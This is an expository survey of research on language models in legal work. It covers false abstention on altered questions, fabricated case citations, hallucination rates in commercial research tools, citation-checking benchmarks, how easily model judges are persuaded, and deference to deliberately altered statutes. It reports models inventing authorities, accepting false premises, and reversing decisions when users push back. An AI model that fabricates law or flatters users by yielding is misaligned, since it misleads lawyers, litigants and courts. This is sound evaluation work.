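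### A model that runs on a firm's own computer

Many firms can't send client documents to an outside service. Demir therefore trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 altered questions in about 90 minutes on one workstation graphics card. Before this training, the model's wrong-pick rate was 21.8%, lower than that of any model in the main test, but it declined 58.1% of the questions that had an answer.

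The model behaved almost exactly like Jev when it was trained to copy Jev's probabilities without seeing any correct answers, with a wrong-pick rate of 31.2% and a false abstention rate of 24.6%. Training on the correct answers brought it close to Gemini, with a wrong-pick rate of 38.1% and a false abstention rate of 7.2%. The training questions were altered in the same way as the test questions, so the model may do worse when an authority is missing for some other reason.

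### Larger models and other kinds of absence

Most of the ten models are small and cheap. The generative ones ran at the lowest nonzero reasoning setting, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. They could reply only with an option's letter or "none". The test did not include the three models that led LegalBench in October 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for models of that class on questions with the right holding removed.

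The closest evidence on larger models comes from medicine. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 medical questions. All 23 models answered without written reasoning, and accuracy fell for 21 of them. Gemma4-31B-IT dropped from 82.3% to 65.9%, and Baichuan-M3-235B, a much larger model trained for medicine, dropped from 72.1% to 51.1%. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, but the study doesn't show how a large model would do with time to reason.

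*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested larger commercial models on legal multiple choice, but hid the question instead of removing the correct answer. Given only the options, GPT-5.6 chose the right one on 51.5% of 8,128 questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, where guessing would get 25%. Ovcharov had kept these questions because a smaller model couldn't reliably answer them from the options alone. A strong model can apparently recognise which option reads like real law. That skill should be less useful on CaseHOLD, where the wrong options are also real holdings, though running the altered questions with the passage hidden would test this.

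Demir used one prompt for each kind of model, and the wording may matter a great deal. Demir asked which holding the citing court gave, which implies that one of the listed holdings is right, and only the sixth option suggested otherwise. When Du and colleagues left the correct answer in place and added an option to abstain, the same version of Jev abstained on 4.4% of questions, compared with its 26.2% false abstention rate on CaseHOLD. Jev's tendency to abstain clearly varies, but the subject and the wording both differed, so it's hard to know which mattered more.

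The models' familiarity with the cases may also have affected the results. Gemini had clearly learned much of this case law. On a sample of 406 original questions, it picked the right holding 74.4% of the time when given only the case's name and citation, compared with 20% for guessing. Replacing the names and citations with invented ones lowered the ten models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they don't depend on that knowledge to answer the original questions. Demir didn't run this check on the altered questions, where a model could reject option C directly by recalling what *Bernal* actually held.

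The test also covers only one way authority can be missing. A listed case might state the right rule but have since been overruled, or come from a court whose decisions don't bind the judge. Its holding would still fit the passage, so a model that had learned to reject poor fits would have no reason to abstain.

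## Citations in drafted documents and commercial research tools

A lawyer drafting a brief asks for a case that supports her point, and sometimes no such case exists. Her request includes neither the list of holdings nor the "none" option that models get in the altered CaseHOLD questions. One question written to test research tools is a request for a case holding that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. The tool should respond that its search found nothing and, ideally, warn that the theory is probably wrong.

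Producing a case proves that it exists, but a claim that a case does not exist is harder to justify, because a search that finds nothing may only mean that the database is incomplete. Anyone who checks the citations afterwards faces the same difficulty.

### General models without a database

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four general-purpose models about randomly selected federal cases. The questions ranged from whether a case existed to what it held and how it related to another case. GPT-4 did best but still gave false answers to 58% of the questions, while Llama 2 gave false answers to 88%. The models did better on newer and more prominent cases.

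Questions like these usually have an answer, so the rates mostly measure gaps in the models' knowledge of case law. Dahl and colleagues tested infeasible requests separately by asking questions that rested on a false legal premise, and the models often answered as if the premise were true. The models also estimated their own certainty poorly, and a model needs good estimates to abstain when it should.

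The 58% error rate from Dahl and colleagues is probably too low. They graded answers about a case's main holding by checking whether two answers from the same model contradicted each other, so a model that repeated the same mistake would pass. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of these answers by hand in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so at least 73 of the 115 were wrong.

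All four models are obsolete, but the study is still useful as a baseline for later models and for products that search a legal database.

### Fabricated cases in drafts

Liu and colleagues also tested drafting. They collected court filings that contained AI fabrications, reconstructed prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. Each version had been the free default at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. In one prompt, a plaintiff wants to object to a magistrate judge's recommendation that she pay the court's filing fees. The prompt includes her reasons and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

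The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which Liu and colleagues looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if its name and its reporter reference belonged to different cases. For example, a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348 counts because the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

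The fabrication rate was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o released in mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase since 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it doesn't show that fabrication will keep rising. The prompts came from filings where something had already gone wrong, so ordinary requests may produce fewer fabrications. But the count excludes real cases cited for claims they don't support.

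Liu and colleagues don't report for how many of the 92 prompts the requested support exists. A model might have invented a case because it couldn't recall a suitable real one, or because there was none, which would make the request infeasible. Lawyers could distinguish the two by first searching for authority on each prompt, which would also allow the test to measure an abstention rate.

### Why checking gets harder

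If each model answered each prompt once, the average draft had about 11 citations. At a fabrication rate of 1.23%, and assuming independent errors, such a draft has a 13% chance (1 − 0.9877¹¹) of containing at least one fabrication. At 6.57%, the chance is 53%. Doubling the number of citations to 22 at the 1.23% rate would raise the chance from 13% to 24%.

Newer models write more citations per document. A fabricated citation looks just like a real one, so someone has to check every citation. Twice as many citations therefore take twice as much checking, even if the fabrication rate stays the same.

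Each citation can also take longer to check. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had each been cited more than 500 times in other documents, so they were mostly landmarks that a lawyer would recognise and find easily. For the GPT-4o version with the widest range, the median was 105 citations. A lesser-known case may suit the client's facts better, but it is less likely to be in a free database, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search.

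People without lawyers are the least able to pay for checking citations. If they don't check them, the other side and the court have to. Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations.

### Research tools that search before answering

Commercial legal research tools address this problem with retrieval-augmented generation. Each tool searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval in Westlaw's tool reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

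Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running them, to avoid accusations that they had chosen ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. They entered each question into the products by hand in spring 2024 and graded the answers themselves.

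An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. An incomplete answer either declined the question or gave correct information without citing authority.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41 | 25 | 33 | 45 |
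| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | 17 | 47 |

*Percentages from Magesh and colleagues. The last column is a calculation from the other three.*

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. Ask Practical Law AI appears as safe as Lexis+ AI in the third column only because it gave so many incomplete answers. Nearly half of its full answers contained an error.

Westlaw's tool wrote longer answers than Lexis+ AI, averaging 350 words compared with 219, so it had more chances to make a mistake. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI would make a mistake in about 26% of answers as long as Westlaw's. Length might then explain roughly half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 17% error rate and Westlaw's 33%.

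The figures are reasonably reliable for a hand-graded study. A fourth person regraded a sample of 48 answers without seeing the original grades, and 85% of the new grades matched. With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw. The journal version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), reports the same rates.

Many of the examples that Magesh and colleagues give involve a real authority. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. In another answer, it reported that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. It also attributed a company's promise to the court that was describing the promise.

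Retrieval can make legal errors easier to miss, because an answer may link to a relevant case and still misstate the law. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and linked to the decision that overruled it.

### How the tools handled false premises

The tools were more accurate on the 22 false-premise questions than on any other kind, partly because Magesh and colleagues graded these questions differently. They counted a refusal as correct if the tool reported that it had found no relevant sources. This is fair for the sunlight question but too generous when the user has a mistaken belief about a real case, because such a reply does not correct the belief.

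With only 22 questions, each answer is worth about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between tools mean little. The comparison with GPT-4 is also slightly unfair because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have made it less likely to question a premise.

Individual answers varied in quality. When asked whether a six-year time limit applied to a certain kind of whistleblower claim, Lexis+ AI explained that Congress had since changed the law and cited the current section. But when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real decision by a different judge. That decision was unpublished, and only one later case outside the same dispute had cited it. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff named Luther.

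Before the main test, Magesh and colleagues gave Ask Practical Law AI the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. The tool's answer accepted the premise and added more false information about the case. The published rates exclude this answer.

### What the vendors said

The first version of the study compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and left out Westlaw's main research tool. TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* quotes Legal Tech News as reporting that many people considered the two products too different to compare. They had a point, because Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by in-house lawyers instead of the general body of case law, which explains many of its incomplete answers.

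Critics said one product was an unfair choice to test, but Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company granted access after the first results came out, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the product the critics had objected to.

LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the test. It also clarified that it promised only "that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", not perfection. By that definition, the answer about Judge Wilgarten contains no hallucination, because its link leads to a real case, but a buyer who took "hallucination-free" to describe the whole answer would be misled.

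The study provides little evidence about the versions on sale in late 2026. The Vals AI tests described earlier give a more current picture of legal research, but they don't replace the study's error rates, because an answer can fail for being incomplete even if everything in it is true.

### Five errors that a checker has to find

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test whether other software can catch the mistakes that drafting models and research tools make. It contains 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and 300 model-written holdings from the study by Dahl and colleagues. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into half of the brief excerpts.

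The errors are of five types. A pincite is the exact page on which the cited material appears.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 caught | Claude Code caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Case name mismatch | *Cinel v. Connick* becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, with the same reference | 100.0 | 83.8 |
| Incorrect pincite | Page 514 becomes page 511 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
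| Misquotation | "Falls within" becomes "resides within" inside quotation marks | 95.2 | 71.7 |
| Misrepresented content | A holding about certain rules becomes one about any private policies | 83.2 | 66.4 |

*Percentages from Liu and colleagues. Claude Code ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8.*

GPT-5 worked as an agent, meaning that it could take up to 30 steps per excerpt to search CourtListener and the web and read opinions. It found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without those tools. The first figure is its recall, the share of real errors that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its flags that point to a real error, and the F1 score combines the two:

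F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 40.8%, so about six in ten of its warnings were false.

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent citations may overstate its ability to detect fabricated ones. Liu and colleagues created these citations with reporter series that don't exist, so a model could reject many of them without searching. Citations that models fabricate themselves can be more plausible, with a real reporter and a reasonable volume number. The name mismatches are probably a better test, and GPT-5 caught all of those too.

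Pincites were hard to check because many free copies of opinions lack the page numbers of the printed reporters. A checker often has no way to confirm the page, and the right output is then "unable to verify".

### False alarms in a real brief

Claude Code missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised far fewer false alarms. Its recall was 62.8% and its precision 76.1%, for an F1 score of 68.8%, the best in the test. Claude Code used different search software, so the result doesn't show which underlying model is better at checking.

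The published rates imply about 314 errors in the 390 test excerpts. GPT-5 missed about 49 of them and raised about 385 false alarms, while Claude Code missed 117 and raised about 62. GPT-5 would be the better choice if a missed error were at least five times as bad as a false alarm, and most lawyers would probably agree that it is.

But nearly a quarter of the citations in the test contain errors, and a careful firm's briefs should have far fewer. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and two are wrong. If the test rates held, GPT-5 would raise about 36 false alarms and find 1.7 of the two errors on average. Claude Code would raise about six and find 1.3. A missed error would now have to be about 70 times as bad as a false alarm for GPT-5 to be worth the extra work. That might be true for an appeal in which one invented case could bring sanctions, but it's much less likely for routine filings.

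Checking is also slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations. Running out of steps caused 37% of its missed errors. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, and checking it at the same pace would take over 4,000 steps.

The checkers found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had missed in the original briefs, including misspelled case names and a volume number with two digits swapped. The briefs were all written before ChatGPT existed.

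### When the checker has the whole opinion

Misrepresentation is the hardest error for a reader to notice, and it remains a problem even when the checker already has the source text. Demir and Canbaz gave seven models the full text of a New York Court of Appeals decision and a short claim about it, using PARCEL, their benchmark of 3,396 claims. The decision may support the claim, contradict it, or not address it, for example because the claim mentions a precedent the court never discussed.

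The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified 97% of the claims correctly. Across all seven models, 15.4% of the absent claims were wrongly classified as supported, compared with 4.3% of the contradicted ones. Llama 3.3 70B made this error on nearly half of the absent claims, even though its overall accuracy was 81%.

The opposite happened when models calculated tax, where they abstained more often over a missing number than over a contradiction. An important difference is that a missing income figure leaves a gap in the calculation, while a model has to read the whole opinion to establish that nothing in it supports a claim.

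Invented precedents were the hardest absent claims to detect, with an average accuracy of 72%. Some other mistakes are more debatable. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion gave only the section number of the traffic law, so the benchmark labels the claim absent, but most models accepted it. Demir and Canbaz attribute this to the models relying on outside knowledge. But a lawyer could reasonably use those words for that offence, and a checker that rejected them would annoy its users.

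The 97% figure also warrants caution because Gemini 3 Flash Preview extracted the real examples on which the claims are based and appears to have written the claims too. Its own wording may be easier for it to classify.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since only eight claims were wrongly accepted by all seven. A system that accepted a claim only if all seven labelled it supported would let through at most those eight errors. But it could also reject as many as 15% of supported claims, compared with an average of 2.2% for a single model.

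### A case missing from the database

Most automated checks begin by looking up whether the cited authority exists. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) showed how strongly the result depends on the database. Ovcharov took 400 answers from four models to questions about Ukrainian law and checked the statutes they cited against a database built from citations in court decisions. When the database had about 467,000 citation records, 15% to 21% of the cited provisions were missing from it, which looked like a serious fabrication problem. When he checked the same answers against a later version with 331 million records, only 0.1% to 1.1% were missing.

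Rarely cited provisions disappear first from a small database. If it holds a random share p of all citation records, and courts have cited a provision k times, the probability that the provision appears in it is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.15%, a provision cited 2,000 times has a 95% chance of being included, while one cited 100 times has a 14% chance. A model that cites less familiar law will therefore seem to fabricate more, even if every citation is real.

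Ovcharov also checked 54 provisions that the small database had flagged in answers from a fifth system, his own company's product, and found that all 54 exist. The large database flagged only four provisions from the whole test. Two were clearly fabricated, with article numbers beyond the end of their codes. The third was a real article that no court in the database had cited. He couldn't classify the fourth, which may have been repealed.

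Results were far more accurate with the larger database, and the models' scores were closer together. With 100 questions per model, no difference between any two models was statistically reliable with either database, although the wider spread of scores with the small one made a ranking look meaningful. These results cover only one country's statutes, and a citation that passes the check may still misrepresent the law.

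The same problem affects free databases of American cases. When Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, CourtListener had no match for 2,854 (about 10%). Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw or Lexis reference numbers. A checker that treated every failed search as a fabrication would report a higher fabrication rate for these human-written briefs than the 6.57% that Liu and colleagues found for GPT-5.1.

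Some models mistakenly flag genuine citations more often than others. The LePhantomCite test includes 132 genuine citations that CourtListener couldn't match. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. GPT-5 confirmed another 40 through other sources, for example by finding a later court document that cited the same case. It correctly left 33 more undecided after its searches were inconclusive.

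## Models deciding disputes under persuasion and conflicting authority

A court could also ask a model to decide a dispute or to recommend a decision to a judge. The model would then have to apply valid law regardless of which side argued better. It would also have to be open to persuasion by either side, because a judge whom no argument can move hasn't given the parties a hearing.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the advocate affects the decision. Their first results appeared in April 2026, and a longer version added tests of argument order and one-sided persuasion. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Each had at least one dissenting judge, which they took to mean that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. OpenAI's o1 summarised the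 opinions in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal arguments.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates, each writing arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. The advocates saw the facts and the legal question, and for half of the arguments they also saw what the real lawyers had argued. In each trial, a judge model read the facts, the question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named a winner. Suttle and Lillis ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judge models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately.

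### How much the advocate mattered

Chance decided which advocate argued for which party, so each advocate would win about half of its trials before a judge that ignored the arguments. Pairwise persuadability measures how far a judge model departs from that:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here, n is the number of trials between two advocates, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers each won. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is 0.25.

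Doubling p₂ gives the number that matters to a litigant, which is how much swapping advocates changes its chance of winning. In that example, a party wins 75% of the time on average with the stronger advocate and 25% with the weaker one, a difference of 50 percentage points on the same facts and law.

| Judge model | Stronger advocate's win rate, most uneven pairing | Decision changed when order reversed | Changed by opposing argument, new request | Changed by opposing argument, after its own decision |
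|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 76 | 23 | 29 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 82 | 26 | 93 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90 | 16 | 76 | 59 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63 | 58 | 82 | 77 |

*Percentages for seven of the 20 judge models, from Suttle and Lillis. The first column covers arguments written from the facts alone. The first three models ran at their higher reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns.*

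Swapping the two advocates would change a party's chance of winning by about 34 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and about 79 with DeepSeek-chat. The most uneven pairing was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of trials, depending on the judge.

The lower end of that range slightly overstates persuasion, because the measure counts any departure from an even split, including those due to chance. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ruled at random would still appear to favor the "stronger" advocate in about 54% of trials.

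A low persuadability score can also indicate unreliable judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning seemed hard to persuade, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties. It probably couldn't identify the better argument and chose partly at random.

Some of the other changes in that column may also be due to chance. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt would disagree in 8% to 15% of cases. Reversing the order changed 11% of its decisions, which is within that range. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree in at most 6% of cases. Reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Running the same prompts twice with the arguments included would have been a better control.

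The last two columns come from a test in which a model first decided a case from the facts alone and then read a GPT-5.1 argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when the argument came in a new request, but in 55% when it came as a reply to the model's decision. A clerk or party who disputed a model's draft ruling would create the second situation. A court that used this model would do better to put both sides' arguments in a new request than to let one side reply to the draft.

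### Why some arguments won

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the effects of legal content and style. If judge models respond to content, giving advocates the real lawyers' arguments should help weak advocates more than strong ones and narrow the gaps between them. The gaps narrowed for 14 of the 20 judge models, but never by a statistically significant amount.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argued against a copy of itself, and only one side had the real arguments. That side won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant. The content of the arguments evidently had some effect, but the test leaves most of GPT-5.1's advantage over GPT-4o unexplained.

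One possible explanation is that GPT-5.1 argued from the text of the law more often. It built its main argument on the text in 35% of its submissions, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. Arguments from the text won more often than arguments from the law's purpose, but an advocate may argue from purpose because the text favors the other side. The labels for argument type are also unreliable, since the model that assigned them agreed with the human-based labels for the main argument only half the time.

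Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, and each chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than they would have by guessing. Both graduates and the judge models rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the judge models rated GPT-4o lowest. The judge models may be responding to something that trained readers don't value, but the graduates agreed so little that it's hard to know what trained readers value.

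### Law that has changed, and sources that mislead

The judge models in that study had no statutes to read, so it didn't test whether they could identify the law in force. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts in which one act repeals, replaces, extends, corrects or completes the other.

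One paper compares law with medicine along four axes. Recall is accuracy without any source, grounding is accuracy with a genuine source, and "confidence" is accuracy with a source that a model has subtly altered to mislead the reader. The fourth axis is how much accuracy changes with the question's format. The paper refers to legal and medical models, but the same seven general models answered both sets of questions.

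One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the quotas for saithe, while herring stayed under an older regulation. The altered version adds that the new regulation applies to all fishing voyages and replaces all temporary arrangements. It also moves the herring provisions to a less obvious place.

| Model | Law: no source | Law: genuine source | Law: altered source | Medicine: no source | Medicine: genuine source | Medicine: altered source |
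|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 |

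*Accuracy in percent, from Molfetta and colleagues. Guessing would score 25% in law.*

Genuine sources raised accuracy by 21 to 36 points in law but by only 1 to 3 in medicine. The study design explains part of this difference, because the legal questions were about the supplied documents, while the medical sources were background passages written by a model.

In law, six of the seven models scored below the level of guessing when given altered sources. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 70.5% with no source to 14.0%, so it must have changed a correct answer on at least 56 of every 100 questions.

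The table in Molfetta and colleagues' paper only weakly supports their conclusions that the problem is worst in law and that larger models defer more to false authority. Four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law when the source was altered. The two GPT-OSS models had almost the same score in law despite their difference in size, and they resisted best in medicine. Llama 3.1 8B resisted best in law but also gained least from genuine sources, so it may have made less use of the sources it was given.

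It's also debatable whether following the altered text is a mistake. A lawyer who received only the altered fishing regulation would probably conclude that it covered herring. The prompt warned that details might be misleading, but the model had no way to abstain or look up the official text. A model that relied on its memory instead of the documents would also have done much worse when the documents were genuine. It is safer for a court to take legislation directly from the official source than to rely on the model to detect a false version.

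With genuine sources, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 62% of the questions on repealed acts, whether or not the repeal was explicit, while Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 99%. Molfetta and colleagues infer that current models lack the logic to tell whether a provision remains in force, but Gemini's score contradicts this, at least when the model is given both acts. The score may be slightly too high because another Gemini model wrote the questions. GPT-5.4 also did far worse at choosing between versions of a statute.

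The format tests showed the same pattern as CaseHOLD. On a set of older legal questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 87% to 52% when "None of the provided options is correct" replaced the right answer. The model scored 65% when given the original options without the question.

### An examination for a Polish appeal board

Writing a full judgment requires finding the law, applying it and explaining the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, on the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but, unlike them, could search statutes, commentary and past rulings.

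On the 50-question knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude scored 40% because usage limits let it answer only 30 questions in time, and it got 20 of those right. The examiners had expected more than 90%.

All three failed the written judgment. Passing required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the judgments using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

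| Part (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

*Points from the examining committee / points from GPT-4o, as reported by Karp and colleagues.*

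The committee gave no points to any model for its use of legal provisions. The judgments misapplied real articles and cited invented ones, including an Article 514(4) of the procurement law. According to the examiners, GPT-4.1 also "invented a problem not present in the case". GPT-4o gave every judgment 28 out of 30 points for its use of provisions.

The paper's account of the errors isn't fully reliable. It faults Claude for using one adjudicator instead of three and GPT-4.1 for using several instead of one, although both models were deciding the same case.

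The system that prepared the judgments could label an allegation "undecidable" if crucial facts were missing or contradictory. The label distinguishes a claim that fails from one that nobody can assess, but Karp and colleagues don't report how accurately the system applied it.

GPT-4o graded only three texts, so the result doesn't justify the paper's general title. On PLawBench, a model's scores correlated well with those of human experts, but they would correlate just as well if the model were too generous by the same amount every time. Anyone who uses a model as a grader should also compare its average score with the experts'.

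Newer models have replaced all three candidates and GPT-4o, so these marks can't show how a current model would do. The other two studies are also ageing. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis finished their tests, and the newest model they used as a judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What a persuasive argument tells a court

In the advocacy trials, a party's chance of winning depended heavily on which model wrote its submission, even though the facts and the law stayed the same. A persuasive argument therefore reflects the advocate's skill and may be weak evidence that the claim has a basis. Good presentation also misled the Polish examiners, who at first thought the judgments looked legally valid.

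The trials don't show that a model would accept a baseless claim, because each side in a split appeal had a case good enough to convince at least one experienced judge. Testing baseless claims would require giving the stronger advocate a position with no authority behind it and seeing whether that side could still win. A particularly hard test would use spurious arguments built from true facts, like those in the trade-secret experiment.

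The basis of a claim needs a separate check before anyone weighs the arguments, whatever a court's rules on judges' use of AI allow. In the fishing case, someone would confirm from the official text which regulation covered herring on that date. Comparing the two sides' submissions would not reveal the older regulation if neither mentioned it.

### Whether human judges do better

Advocacy also sways human judges; otherwise, litigants would have little reason to pay more for better lawyers. Judges are supposed to be open to argument, and a judge who changes her mind because a lawyer raised a point she had missed has probably improved the decision. Suttle and Lillis make a similar point and don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be. Their study has no results for human judges, so it can't show that models are worse than human judges.

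A fair comparison would give judges from the same jurisdictions the same facts and the same pairs of arguments, with advocates again randomly assigned to parties. A judge can't come to the same case fresh a second time, so a different judge would have to decide the version with the advocates swapped. Seven judges each deciding all 15 cases once would produce 105 decisions for one pair of advocates. If the decisions were independent, they would be enough to estimate the stronger advocate's win rate to within about 10 points and to distinguish a judge like DeepSeek-chat from one like Gemini 3 Pro.

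The comparison would also need cases with a settled answer, because nobody can say whether a change of mind on a hard question was a mistake. A judge who abandons settled law because of a good argument has clearly erred. Both groups should be able to look up the authorities, since judges ordinarily can.

Even if models and judges turned out to be equally persuadable, models would be easier to exploit. A party with access to the court's model could privately try hundreds of versions of an argument, which it could not do with a human judge, and file the one that won most often.

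## What courts and lawmakers require of people who use these tools

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing that law. The rule is decades older than language models and doesn't mention them. A lawyer who finds no authority for her point can admit that and ask the court to extend the law.

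### From *Mata* to *Mercante*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the airline and the court challenged the cases, the lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, in response to a request that was impossible to fulfill because the cases did not exist.

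In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found bad faith, largely because they had stood by the cases after being challenged. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the line that ties the error to Rule 11: "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The database lists a few earlier incidents, including one in Brazil and one in Western Australia, but later courts quote *Mata*.

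In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer had written a draft, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it. The court fined him $10,000 and sent its opinion to the State Bar. But it refused to award the other side its legal fees, because the opposing lawyers hadn't reported the fabrications. The court told lawyers to read and verify every citation personally, whatever its source.

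In March 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. Their appeal briefs contained fake citations and misrepresentations, so checking that each case existed would have caught only some of the errors. Three weeks later, in *Farris*, the same court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI product sold with Westlaw. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

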